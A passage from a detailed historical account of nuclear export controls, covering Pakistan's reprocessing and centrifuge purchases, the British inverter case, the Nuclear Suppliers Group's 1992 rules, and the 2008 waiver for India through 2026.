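About 85 per cent of the licences were for minor exports, and the government issued those on time. It was late in issuing the vast majority of licences for major exports, including reactors and highly enriched uranium, although the delays were shrinking. Most delays occurred because buyers did not meet the American conditions, there were problems with particular countries, or agencies still had questions. The delays were therefore partly a result of the law working as intended, but they also hurt reliable customers, whom Congress had promised prompt service.

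Foreign governments were generally reluctant to renegotiate, and the effort had apparently strained relations with some of them. The auditors thought the yearly presidential order allowing trade with Europe to continue "may be an irritant that serves no useful purpose". They advised Washington to keep negotiating where it could while honouring the existing agreements.

The act's rewards had fared worst. The auditors found that the assurances of fuel either had not materialised or were not much of an incentive. The international fuel authority had made little progress, and other countries seemed to consider the United States a "lukewarm" participant in the IAEA's talks on the subject. An American offer to store limited amounts of foreign used fuel had led to nothing, and the auditors said the government should carry it out or withdraw it. The programme to help developing countries find other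 sources of energy had no dedicated funding.

These failures mattered more as the market for enriched uranium changed. In the mid-1970s buyers had worried about shortages, but by 1981 the auditors expected a worldwide surplus within a few years. A guaranteed supply is worth less to a buyer who can choose among several sellers. The Department of Energy was building more enrichment capacity anyway, but the auditors observed that this would not reassure foreign buyers, who doubted that the United States would keep its word.

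The auditors could not say how much the act had contributed to the successes and setbacks since 1978. No further country had acknowledged a nuclear explosion, twelve more had ratified the NPT, and Spain had moved towards full-scope safeguards. But India and South Africa still refused such safeguards, and other suppliers had made major sales of sensitive technology over American objections. The auditors found that the act had not had "an apparent impact" on the countries that worried them most.

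The auditors still recommended keeping the law, with limited amendments. They argued that three years was too short to judge a law that depended on long negotiations with other governments, and that it had at least made the danger of proliferation better known abroad. They also expected controls on civilian trade to matter more as more countries built reactors. But they acknowledged that civilian nuclear energy was only one of several routes to a bomb, so even a well-run export law could not guarantee that it would prevent proliferation. They named Pakistan as the most notable country that appeared to be seeking nuclear explosives, and it was by then buying parts for its own enrichment plant.

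## Pakistan, Iraq and the rules agreed in 1992

Pakistan had also tried to buy a complete plant, and in early 1976 it signed a contract with France for a reprocessing plant at Chashma. The plant would be under IAEA safeguards, so the sale was compatible with the London guidelines. But Pakistan's only nuclear power station was the small Canadian reactor at Karachi, so it had very little fuel to reprocess. That March the head of its atomic energy commission announced plans for twenty-four nuclear power stations by the end of the 1990s. *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* (Craig, 2014) reports that the British embassy thought the announcement was meant for a foreign audience.

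British intelligence analysts concluded that the plant had no economic purpose and that Pakistan wanted plutonium for weapons. They thought safeguards would make this almost impossible at first, but that Pakistan might eventually repudiate them and keep both the plant and the skills it had gained from running it.

### How France withdrew

President Giscard d'Estaing came to regard the deal as a "bad mistake", but he didn't want to appear to give in to American pressure. The Ford administration had offered Pakistan arms if it gave up the plant, and the Carter administration cut off economic aid in September 1977. France meanwhile offered to redesign the plant to use co-processing, a method whose product would be useless for weapons. Pakistan's refusal helped persuade French officials that it wanted a bomb. France also had less to lose by then. According to Craig, it had concluded, as Britain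 had, that reprocessing other countries' fuel at home paid better than selling them the technology.

France appears to have ended its contract with Pakistan in 1978, though Stewart writes that it told Pakistan of the cancellation in March 1977. According to Craig's archival account, a French envoy was still in Islamabad in July 1978 asking the Pakistanis to accept a delay or a cancellation, and they refused. Giscard then wrote to General Zia ul-Haq, who had taken power from Bhutto the year before, and on 23 August Zia announced that the deal was off. France may have privately signalled its intentions in 1977.

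Washington wanted a public French statement to show Congress. Giscard's government refused, because it feared that the Gaullist opposition would accuse it of bowing to the Americans. Pakistan looked for other suppliers to help finish the plant, and the National Security Archive (2011) cites a description of what the French left behind as an "empty shell". The suppliers' guidelines had called only for restraint. France gave up the sale because of American pressure, its own doubts and Pakistan's refusal of the redesign.

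### Enrichment from ordinary parts

By then Pakistan was working on a second route to a bomb. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had taken centrifuge designs from the enrichment company Urenco. According to Stewart, he passed them to Pakistan in 1974 and went home in 1975 to run the programme.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium, inside a fast-turning rotor. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands in a cascade, each feeding the next. The motors need a special power supply because a simple two-pole motor turns once for each cycle of the current, and mains current, at 50 cycles a second, would turn it only 3,000 times a minute. An inverter, a device that can raise the frequency to 1,000 cycles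 a second, lets the same motor turn 60,000 times a minute.

The London guidelines' rule on copied plants did not help, because no government had approved the transfer of Khan's designs and so none could attach conditions to it. Pakistan then needed parts, and bought many from European firms that also sold to ordinary factories.

### The British discovery

In late 1976 E. S. Harris, who ran Emerson Electric Industrial Controls in Swindon, received an enquiry about inverters from TEAM Industries, a West German consultancy acting for a government ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Harris had sold similar inverters to British Nuclear Fuels, the state fuel company, and guessed that these were for centrifuges too. He told British Nuclear Fuels, which alerted the Department of Energy in early December. Harris also pointed out that the order was worth £400,000 and would save jobs.

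Officials disagreed about how seriously to take this. British Nuclear Fuels looked at the specifications and said the inverters could only be for centrifuges. Denis Fakley of the Ministry of Defence thought the affair might be "wholly innocent". Michael James of the Department of Energy believed the company but worried that the government would "look pretty silly" if it stopped the sale and the inverters turned out to be for a paper mill. He also asked why the intelligence services had reported nothing. British law did not require a licence for inverters.

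In January 1977 a British employee at Urenco's Dutch plant reported that Pakistan had asked for ten kilograms of uranium hexafluoride and was buying hexafluoride-resistant valves from a Swiss firm. Britain asked West Germany whether German export law covered TEAM's purchase of the inverters. The West Germans took nine months to give a clear answer. They agreed that the inverters were for a centrifuge plant, but said their law did not apply because a British company was making and exporting them. British government lawyers thought West Germany was responsible, since TEAM was the firm selling to Pakistan. Both positions were reasonable, so neither government stopped the sale.

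Emerson shipped the first batch in the autumn of 1977. Soon afterwards, Ministry of Defence analysts estimated that each inverter could run a cascade of 1,000 centrifuges, and that the whole order could support ten or more weapons a year. They advised stopping the export if possible.

In March 1978 Harris reported another enquiry for a much larger order, this time through a British agent called Weargate. Pakistan said the inverters were for a textile mill. A British diplomat in Islamabad knew the factory and reported that it could not spin cloth.

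This time Britain consulted Washington formally. In *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, a State Department memorandum to Joseph Nye, Locke (1978) agreed that inverters might fall within the "spirit if not the letter" of the trigger list, but added that the United States had no information that Pakistan was working on centrifuges. Nye questioned the quality of the British evidence. Craig finds that American officials, whose policy centred on reprocessing, gave enrichment a low priority for months.

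### Why the trigger list did not cover inverters

The trigger list covered items designed or prepared specially for nuclear use. *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W* (1978), from the British parliamentary record Hansard, shows how this worked in practice. When the Labour MP Frank Allaun asked about the sale to Pakistan, Tony Benn, the energy secretary, replied that equipment "specially designed" for centrifuge plants had not needed a licence at the time of the sale, but now did. The new rule closed the gap for centrifuges and their purpose-made parts, but it still did not clearly cover inverters, which a firm could truthfully describe as power supplies for electric motors.

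Whether an item was specially designed depended on the maker's purpose, even though the danger came from what the buyer meant to do with it. The same inverter could run a textile machine or a centrifuge cascade. A supplier could learn the intended use only by asking who the buyer was, where the equipment was going and what else the buyer had ordered.

Safeguards, which the trigger list required, did not suit inverters either. Inspectors can count the fuel in a reactor, but it would have made little sense to send them to check a power supply in an ordnance factory. Governments needed to decide whether to sell the inverters at all.

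In January 1979 a British official, whom Stewart quotes, said that treating every dual-use export as suspect would "seriously penalize" British exporters, while accepting any reasonable explanation would risk diversion to a weapons programme.

### Controls in Britain and appeals abroad

The Department of Trade doubted that controls would work. *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023), a summary of a letter in the British files, gives the main objections. Inverters had many industrial uses, several countries made them, and a refusal might only delay Pakistan while forcing a British firm to break its contract. *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) adds that Pakistan already had inverters from the earlier order, full information on their design and engineers who could maintain them. An ordinary electronics company could probably make more. Emerson's personnel manager told the press there was "nothing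 magic" about the equipment.

Benn and David Owen, the foreign secretary, favoured control anyway. Owen told Benn that exporters would have to bear the delays and lost orders. Craig notes that the cost was only a few million pounds. In the same period the British government went ahead with a far larger sale of Jaguar strike aircraft to India, although it added to the insecurity behind Pakistan's nuclear programme. Edmund Dell, the trade secretary, still had misgivings but accepted in October 1978 that there was no other practical way to stop the order.

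On 9 November 1978 Britain began to require licences for inverters with an output of 600 to 2,000 cycles a second. The rule defined them by frequency rather than by the maker's purpose, so it did not affect most industrial inverters. It came too late for part of the order. Allaun says in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979) that a third had already gone to Pakistan and the rest was complete but still in the factory.

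*Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023) records why Britain also had to persuade other governments. If it acted alone, Pakistan could place the order elsewhere, and the British manufacturer would lose the business for nothing. Officials sorted the possible sources into groups:

- The United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland already made suitable inverters.
- Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden and Italy had the technology to make them.
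- The Soviet Union, China, India, Israel, Brazil and several others could probably make them if they chose to.

On 26 October Britain began appealing to governments in the first two groups, one capital at a time. It left out the Soviet Union because officials feared Moscow would use the information to improve its standing with Pakistan. Australia, Canada, Italy, Spain and Sweden broadly agreed with the British approach. The Dutch said they might have difficulty getting information about orders. West Germany said its controls already covered inverters, but American officials later had to press it repeatedly before it stopped exporting them.

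The United States sent its own appeal to twelve governments in early November, mainly about equipment for the unfinished reprocessing plant. By August 1981 it had made about 300 such appeals concerning Pakistan. According to a report by Richard Williamson, an American arms control official, these stopped shipments of Swiss centrifuge rotors and some French centrifuge bellows, though 1,000 bellows got through. Williamson judged the effort "relatively successful" because it forced Pakistan to make parts itself, which took longer. The CIA had warned in December 1978 that Pakistan might still acquire the main components it lacked.

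In 1981 Britain sought an agreed rule for centrifuge parts through the Zangger Committee, which was still meeting and which developing countries were less likely to attack as a suppliers' club. But the committee's mandate covered only specially designed nuclear items, so it could do little about dual-use ones.

### Iraq

Unlike India and Pakistan, Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards. It still ran a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, partly at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre near Baghdad where IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel. Inspectors uncovered the extent of the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

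Under full-scope safeguards, a government declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it, and inspectors check that declaration against the records, the seals and the material itself. These checks can reveal that a state has removed declared material, but they are much less likely to reveal a plant it never declared. The IAEA later acknowledged that its system had "focused mainly" on what states declared.

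Suppose the hypothetical country with one imported and one home-built reactor accepts full-scope safeguards but never declares the home-built one. If nobody finds it, inspectors see only 9 of the 18 kilograms of plutonium made each year, the same as under facility safeguards. Full-scope safeguards give inspectors the right to check everything, but they can't check a reactor they don't know about.

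The IAEA could make some of the needed changes under its existing agreements, but others required new legal authority. Concealment in North Korea strengthened the case for that authority, and in May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states could add to their safeguards agreements. A state that accepts the protocol reports on uranium mines, on nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and on the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. It also reports exports of listed nuclear equipment, so the IAEA can compare what a seller says it shipped with what the buyer says it received. Inspectors may visit more places at short notice, usually a day, and take swabs that can pick up particles of enriched uranium. They still can't search a country at will, and NPT membership doesn't oblige a state to accept the protocol.

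### The suppliers meet again

The Netherlands invited the suppliers to The Hague for 5 to 7 March 1991, their first full meeting since September 1977. The meeting, which set up a working group on dual-use exports, began a week after the fighting in the Gulf ended. Inspectors did not establish the scale of Iraq's enrichment work until later that year, so their discoveries can't have prompted the meeting, although governments already knew enough about Iraq's purchasing to be worried. Carlton Thorne, the American who chaired the working group, later said that governments had known about the dual-use problem before the war, but that the war gave them the support they needed to agree quickly.

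Other changes had made agreement possible. In 1990 a committee at the NPT review conference had called on suppliers to require full-scope safeguards. As the Cold War ended, the Western allies were also dropping some nuclear-related goods from the CoCom list, their embargo on strategic exports to communist countries, and wanted another way to control them. Moscow, which Britain had not trusted enough to tell about the inverters thirteen years earlier, welcomed the revival of the group but regretted that new suppliers were absent from The Hague.

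France mattered most for full-scope safeguards. It had blocked the condition in the 1970s, but by March 1991 was ready to accept it and was reconsidering its refusal to join the NPT. In June it announced that it would join. Stewart attributes this to Iraq and to the end of the Cold War, which had made de Gaulle's policy of standing apart less useful. France also wanted to propose disarmament measures for the Middle East, which other governments would have taken less seriously from a country outside the NPT. It formally joined as a nuclear weapon state on 3 August 1992.

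Several governments then acted quickly. *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023), which summarises a working-group meeting in October 1991, reports that Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply and that Italy intended to. Germany proposed adding the condition to the group's guidelines. According to *Pages 10-11 from FCO 177-779* (2023), Germany later preferred a separate statement because it thought that changing the guidelines at once might put off new suppliers.

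### What the suppliers agreed in Warsaw

Twenty-seven countries met in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992 and agreed on a new condition of supply. Under the text in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), they should not authorise exports of items on the trigger list to a state without nuclear weapons unless that state has an agreement in force with the IAEA for safeguards on all nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities. Canada had required this of its own new customers since 1976.

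The statement made two exceptions, both of which later caused disputes. First, a supplier could sell to a country without full-scope safeguards in exceptional cases, if the items were essential for the safe operation of an existing plant and that plant was under safeguards. The supplier was expected to inform the other members and consult them if appropriate. Second, the condition did not apply to existing agreements and contracts. In the statement, the members only "underline the importance" of bringing those sales into line, although the British record of the meeting describes a presumption that this would happen as soon as possible.

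Iraq could have met the new condition, because it had a full-scope safeguards agreement throughout its secret programme. The condition dealt with countries such as India and Pakistan, which openly refused inspection of some of their plants. To counter secret purchasing, the suppliers set up a separate arrangement for dual-use items, with its own guidelines and a list of about 65 items, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992).

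| | Trigger list | Dual-use list |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Nuclear material, plants and specially designed equipment | Industrial goods that could help a weapons programme or an uninspected plant |
| Main condition | Full-scope safeguards in the buyer's country | The supplier judges the risk of diversion before licensing the sale |
| Promises from the buyer | No nuclear explosives; physical protection; limits on retransfer | Stated use and location; no use in explosives or uninspected fuel-cycle work |

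The promises for dual-use items come from a later text of the rules, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*. These promises offer little protection against a buyer who lies. In 1978 the British foreign ministry decided not to ask Pakistan for such a promise, because it expected a false one and would then have had to approve the sale or call Pakistan a liar. A supplier that judges the risk for itself can refuse a sale without proof.

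Members agreed to tell one another when they refused an export licence, so that if the buyer tried a second country, officials there would already know about the refusal. In 1978 Britain had needed a diplomatic campaign to pass on the same kind of warning. The members also agreed to meet at least once a year, and Japan's mission in Vienna became the point of contact for the dual-use arrangement.

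The suppliers still promised only restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and they continued to argue about it for much of the next two decades. During the talks, Britain's Ministry of Defence worried that members might apply the dual-use rules to countries with nuclear weapons and make it harder to buy parts for British warheads.

The next meeting, at Lucerne in spring 1993, approved revised guidelines that included full-scope safeguards. It also set up a working group on sharing information and settled how to admit new members. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, existing members had to agree unanimously, and a newcomer had to accept both sets of guidelines to take part fully.

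### When the group began to work

Stewart argues that the group became a working regime only in these years. In his view, the 1970s meetings produced a list of items and some conditions of sale, but left out full-scope safeguards, dual-use goods, information exchange and arrangements for further meetings. He thinks that if the group had kept meeting, it would probably have coordinated controls on the goods Pakistan and Iraq were buying, even without agreeing on full-scope safeguards.

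The inverter case is good evidence for his argument. According to Locke's memorandum of March 1978, the United States was proposing to put "gray area" items on the group's agenda, but the group did not hold another full meeting for thirteen years. Nine of the eleven countries that Britain had identified as making inverters, or having the technology to make them, were members, so a single meeting could have reached all nine.

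Britain learned of the first order in December 1976, and the group met twice in 1977. Craig finds that Britain did not tell even the Americans until about the beginning of October, after the second meeting. It had spent those months waiting for West Germany, arguing about the evidence and looking for a legal power it did not have. A standing group might have shortened the delay, but its members would still have had to share their suspicions.

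The older view gives more weight to the guidelines of the 1970s. The National Security Archive describes them as a reference for export policy during the years without meetings, and says Washington used them when it pressed other members to stop particular sales. The group's own history, circulated by the IAEA, says the group was inactive between 1978 and 1991 "even though its Guidelines were in place". Britain changed its export law to match the trigger list, according to *Pages 171-180 from FCO 372113* (2023), and officials handling the inverter order first asked whether the list covered it.

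Listing an item did not guarantee a better result, however. The list covered reprocessing equipment but not inverters, yet Williamson judged in 1981 that American appeals had held back Pakistan's enrichment more than its reprocessing. The appeals probably depended more on good intelligence and on persuading particular governments than on the list's wording.

Suppliers had common rules from 1978 and used them, as the older view holds, but Stewart is right that they had no regular way to extend the rules or warn one another until 1992. Even then, the new arrangements took time to work. In April 1994 members were still discussing delays in circulating notices of refused licences, and they decided to introduce a computer system to share them.

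## Exceptions to the 1992 rule, from Russian fuel to India's waiver

In 1992 the suppliers agreed to sell only to states with full-scope safeguards, but each government applies this policy itself. At the NPT review conference in May 2026, the Argentine diplomat Francisco Tropepi described the guidelines as voluntary and said that members carry them out through their own laws and licensing (*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, 2026). All members must agree to change the text, but a single government can decide that a sale falls under one of the exceptions. Russia did this for sales to India, and China for sales to Pakistan, before the group agreed a formal exemption for India in 2008.

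### Fuel for Tarapur

Russia relied on the safety exception in the 1992 rule when it sold India fuel for Tarapur, after French supplies ended in 1993. In *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, Hibbs (2024) writes that Russia dismissed other members' concerns by claiming that not supplying the fuel would raise safety risks.

Russia's reading of the safety exception was generous. A reactor that runs out of fresh fuel loses power and eventually has to shut down, which is expensive but not dangerous in itself. Russia could argue that operators short of fuel would leave old fuel elements in the reactor until some leaked. But if "essential for safe operation" covers the fuel a station burns every year, a supplier can use an exception written for unusual cases to fuel a customer's reactors indefinitely. The clause better fits spare parts and engineering advice, the kind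 of help Canada refused its former customers until 1990.

A supplier could use the exception without the other members' consent, so the other members could object to a sale but not stop it. India gained fuel but no uninspected material, because the IAEA continued to inspect Tarapur.

### Reactors agreed before 1992

The 1992 rule also exempted existing agreements and contracts. India and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1988 on a power station with two reactors at Kudankulam, on India's southern coast. The Soviet Union collapsed before construction started, and Russia continued the project under the old agreement, though the rule would otherwise have forbidden the sale. Russia was still building the reactors in 2011.

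China has relied on the same exemption in Pakistan. It built power reactors at Chashma, where France had once agreed to supply a reprocessing plant. China joined the suppliers' group in 2004. According to Hibbs, it has continued to export nuclear power plants to Pakistan despite many members' objections, claiming that it concluded the agreements for all the plants before 1992.

Russia's claim is easier to accept, because an agreement for a particular station in effect expires when the station is complete. A general cooperation agreement has no such limit, so if it counts as an "existing agreement", a supplier can keep adding reactors to it for decades. The 1992 statement included no test for whether a new reactor belonged to an old agreement, and no procedure for the other members to decide. American lawyers had argued over a similar question about Tarapur in 1980, but the president and Congress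 could settle that dispute.

Both suppliers put the plants they exported under IAEA safeguards, so India and Pakistan returned to facility safeguards for those sales. American companies had no similar exception because the 1978 act still barred them from selling to India. India's nuclear weapons tests in May 1998 added to the obstacles.

### The Hyde Act

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush promised the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, that he would seek changes in American law and international rules to allow full civil nuclear trade with India. Hibbs attributes the promise mainly to strategy, since Washington saw India as a counterweight to China. The United States had pressed the group to adopt the 1992 condition and now wanted India exempted from it.

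Congress responded with the Hyde Act, which Bush signed on 18 December 2006. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets the president exempt an agreement with India from the full-scope requirement and waive that requirement for export licences. He can also waive the 1978 act's cutoff for exploding a nuclear device, but only for what India did before 18 July 2005. The waiver could therefore cover the 1998 tests, but a new test would still trigger the cutoff.

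Before using these powers, the president had to determine that India had met several conditions, including a credible plan to separate its civil and military plants and a safeguards agreement for the civil ones. The suppliers' group also had to decide "by consensus" to permit the trade. Congress had imposed full-scope safeguards in 1978 without waiting for the group, but in 2006 it made the group's approval a condition of relaxing them, which gave every other member a say in whether American companies could sell to India.

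The act also restricted exports of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology. The United States could send India such items only for certain multinational or proliferation-resistant projects, with measures to prevent diversion.

### What India opened and what it kept closed

The two governments agreed on India's separation plan in March 2006. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr, 2011), a report for the US Congress, lists its terms. India had 22 power reactors, of which six were already under safeguards or due to be. It would place eight more, all of which it had built itself, under safeguards by 2014, bringing the total to 14. Four of the eight were at Rajasthan, beside the two reactors that Canada had designed. India would decide for itself whether any future reactor was civil.

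India kept the following outside inspection:

- the other eight power reactors
- its fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume
- its enrichment plants, and its reprocessing plants apart from existing safeguards at one of them
- the research reactors CIRUS and Dhruva, and three heavy-water plants
- military plants such as a prototype naval reactor.

CIRUS therefore remained closed to inspectors until India shut it down in 2010.

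India separated its civil and military nuclear plants partly by location. It kept some plants off the civil side because they stood on a site of strategic significance, even if their own work was not strategic. It also said that a reactor's connection to the electricity grid was irrelevant to the separation, so reactors on the military side would keep supplying civilian electricity.

India's new safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's board approved on 1 August 2008, revived part of the Tarapur dispute. Its preamble said that India might take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies were disrupted. Anil Kakodkar, the head of India's atomic energy commission, described these as "unspecified sovereign actions". Some observers feared that India was again tying its obligations to the supply of fuel. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, answered that the specific clauses on termination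 overrode the preamble. The State Department also reported India's view that safeguards should be regarded as permanent for the purposes of the American agreement.

India also accepted an Additional Protocol, but it omitted most of the provisions in the IAEA's model protocol. It required India only to give the IAEA information about its nuclear exports, so it did not help inspectors find undeclared work inside the country.

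### How the reluctant members came round

The United States showed the other suppliers a first draft of the exemption in March 2006. The draft would have let a member sell to India if it was satisfied that India "continues to fully meet" its commitments on non-proliferation and safeguards. The second draft, which Washington submitted in August 2008 after consulting India, dropped that condition and asked members only to keep in contact and consult one another.

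When the group met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland issued a joint statement saying they had proposed amendments. New Zealand's disarmament minister said about fifty amendments had been proposed in total. Several governments wanted an explicit ban on enrichment and reprocessing technology, and a clause ending all supply if India tested again.

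The members met again from 4 to 6 September. On 5 September Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, issued a statement reaffirming India's voluntary moratorium on testing. According to a commentary by Pacific Forum (2019), the chief American negotiator, John Rood, said the statement provided the "necessary reassurance and momentum". But the second day's talks ended at 2.30 in the morning without agreement, mainly because members disagreed over whether the text should provide for automatic termination after a test. Switzerland and New Zealand accepted a revised text. Austria and Ireland still held out, reportedly with encouragement from China, which called for a third round of talks.

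On 6 September the group adopted the exemption by consensus (Nuclear Suppliers Group, *NSG Public Statement*, 2008). Several governments credited Mukherjee's statement with persuading them. Kerr points out that it contained no new commitment, and that a spokesman for India's governing party had said the day before that India was ready to test "a hundred times" if its national interest required. Hibbs writes that the United States had to pressure some members directly, and the women's peace organisation WILPF condemned its "strong-arm pressure" on six governments. Mukherjee's statement probably mattered because it gave those governments a public reason to accept a decision they found hard to resist.

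### What the waiver did to the rule

The Nuclear Suppliers Group left the 1992 condition in place for every country except India. Its *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) lets members sell India trigger-list and dual-use items for peaceful purposes in civil plants under IAEA safeguards, "notwithstanding" the paragraphs that would forbid it. Members must tell one another at each annual meeting which trigger-list sales they have approved. The group's chair is also to consult India, which has no vote, about changes to the guidelines.

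The text lists India's separation plan, its testing moratorium and its promise not to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lack it as steps India had taken voluntarily. The exemption is "based on" these steps, but the text does not provide for it to lapse if India abandons them. If a member thinks there is a problem, the group meets and can consider a joint response, including an end to supplies. New Zealand declared after the vote that a test would make the exemption "null and void". This was New Zealand's own position, and a collective cutoff would need consensus, so one supplier with contracts in India could block it.

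In December 2009 Russia and India initialled an agreement under which, Kerr reports, Russia would continue to provide fuel even if the agreement ended. By contrast, US law makes it US policy to persuade other suppliers to stop supplying India if the United States suspends its own trade. The 1982 arrangement for French fuel at Tarapur suggests how hard persuading them would be.

Mukherjee said on the day of the decision that it would let India resume full civil nuclear cooperation. The text was narrower, since sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology remained subject to the group's existing call for restraint. Ireland said it understood that no member intended to make such sales. In 2011 the group adopted criteria for them that included NPT membership. The new rule did not name India, but it gave the governments that had wanted a ban in 2008 much of what they had sought.

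### Arguments over the bargain

The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* recounts supporters' argument that the waiver brought more of India's civil plants under inspection. They were partly right. Canada's cutoff in 1976, the American law of 1978 and the 1992 rule had all failed to bring the reactors that India built itself under inspection, while the waiver brought in eight. India also agreed to follow the group's export guidelines, which matters because a country outside the group can sell nuclear goods as well as buy them.

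A supporter of India's 2008 waiver could add that an open exemption with conditions is better than a strained reading of an exception. Russia decided for itself that Tarapur's fuel was a safety matter, whereas the waiver specified which plants could receive exports and required members to report their sales.

WILPF argued that the waiver violated the NPT. That claim is hard to sustain on the treaty's export clause alone, because the clause requires safeguards on what a supplier exports to a state without nuclear weapons, and the waiver keeps those safeguards. The full-scope condition came from the suppliers' own guidelines. Opponents had a better argument under the treaty's ban on helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, if imports freed Indian resources for bombs.

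They also had a strong argument about fairness, because India obtained the trade promised to NPT members while keeping its weapons and eight power reactors outside inspection. In the earlier two-reactor example, the 1992 rule requires inspection of all 18 kilograms of plutonium produced a year, while the waiver would require inspection of only nine.

The waiver also weakened the pressure on countries to accept full-scope safeguards. In 1992, a country that refused them could expect to be shut out of most nuclear trade for as long as it refused. After 2008, it could hope that a powerful country would one day ask the group to exempt it. Pakistan has not received an exemption, though, and India's depended on American support that few other countries could expect. The rule has not collapsed, but the waiver shows that the group can set it aside for a country important enough to its members.

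France signed a cooperation agreement with India within weeks of the waiver, and Russia did so that December. The United States had lobbied hardest for the waiver, but Hibbs reports that plans for 12 plants with American and French companies had not led to any construction by late 2024. Officials in the supplier countries blamed India's law on liability for nuclear accidents, which can make a reactor's supplier pay as well as its operator.

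### Canada as a supplier again

Canada signed a new nuclear cooperation agreement with India on 27 June 2010, thirty-four years after ending the old relationship. In 2013 the two countries settled a supporting arrangement on the information Canada receives. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement between Canada and India*, Canadian nuclear material can go only to plants under IAEA safeguards. The commission, Canada's nuclear regulator, licenses exports only if India gives an assurance of peaceful use for each shipment and the IAEA confirms it has found no misuse.

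The regulator calls this equivalent to Canada's arrangements with other countries. That is fair for the uranium itself, but Canada's 1976 policy had required other buyers without nuclear weapons to open their whole nuclear programmes to inspection. The regulator says it would stop shipments if India broke its treaty with Canada or its safeguards agreement, whereas the 1976 policy would have ended supply after any nuclear explosion.

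The first contract, with the Canadian company Cameco, was for more than seven million pounds of uranium over five years. If that figure refers to uranium oxide, the usual measure in the trade, it comes to about 540 tonnes of uranium a year. CIRUS had used about 10 tonnes of fuel a year. India could therefore have supplied a reactor of that kind from its own mines, which weakens the claim that foreign uranium made its bombs possible. Imports matter more for the eight uninspected power reactors, because each tonne India buys for an inspected reactor frees a tonne of its own uranium for an uninspected one.

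On 2 March 2026, while Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was visiting New Delhi, the two governments announced a much larger deal. The Tribune's *India, Canada ink $2.6 bn uranium supply pact* describes a long-term contract worth C$2.6 billion between Cameco and India's Department of Atomic Energy. The conditions of the 2010 agreement apply, so the uranium must stay in inspected plants. Jairam Ramesh, a senior figure in India's opposition Congress party, credited the contract to the 2008 American agreement. The Canadian regulator traces its own agreement to the decision in Vienna.

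### The group in 2026

In 2016 India applied to join the group, which had formed in response to India's own test. Pakistan applied the same year. Members had agreed in 2001 on factors to consider in judging applicants, including compliance with the NPT, but they had not made NPT membership a requirement. France had belonged to the group for years without joining the treaty.

The members discussed India's membership at Seoul in June 2016 and agreed only to keep discussing it, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). China insisted that any criteria apply to all countries outside the NPT, which would open the way for Pakistan. India wanted the group to judge its application on its own. Hibbs finds that a significant number of members did not favour admitting either India or Pakistan in 2024, though some accounts hold that China alone blocked India. Some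 of those governments support India in principle, and some officials worry about its conduct in three other export control groups it joined between 2016 and 2018.

India needs Nuclear Suppliers Group membership less for trade than for influence. The waiver already lets it import, and members can't revoke the waiver without consensus. As a member, India could block changes to the guidelines and Pakistan's admission. It is still collecting endorsements, and in June 2026 Slovakia reaffirmed a "constructive approach" to its bid, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

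The group's 48 members still cooperate on technical work. They agreed changes to the control lists in 2023, 2024 and 2025, during Russia's war in Ukraine, and the IAEA published the revised lists on 21 April 2026, according to a presentation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026). Western governments have accused Russia of obstructing similar updates in another export control group, the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods. In *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, Russia's delegate to the 2026 NPT review conference condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear plants under safeguards and said that Russia put the suppliers' decisions into its own regulations without delay.

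Agreement is harder to reach on political questions. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the review conference ended in May without a final document, the third in a row to do so. This time Iran and the United States could not agree on how to describe Iran's conduct and the attacks on its plants. *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), published by South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation after the suppliers met in Cape Town in July 2025, reaffirmed the guidelines but did not mention India or new members.

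In November 2026 the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* raised the question of whether the American nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia departs from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 revision of its rules, which the United States helped to write. Unlike India, Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT, so the full-scope condition of 1992 would not by itself prevent the sale.

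## Did the tighter rules slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

After 1974 the suppliers did not regain control of any of the plutonium India already had. They delayed India's first uninspected power reactor by about two years, and shortages held its programme back until the mid-1980s. The evidence suggests that their pressure also prevented or stopped some weapons programmes in other countries, but scholars disagree about how many and about which kind of pressure worked.

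### What India already had

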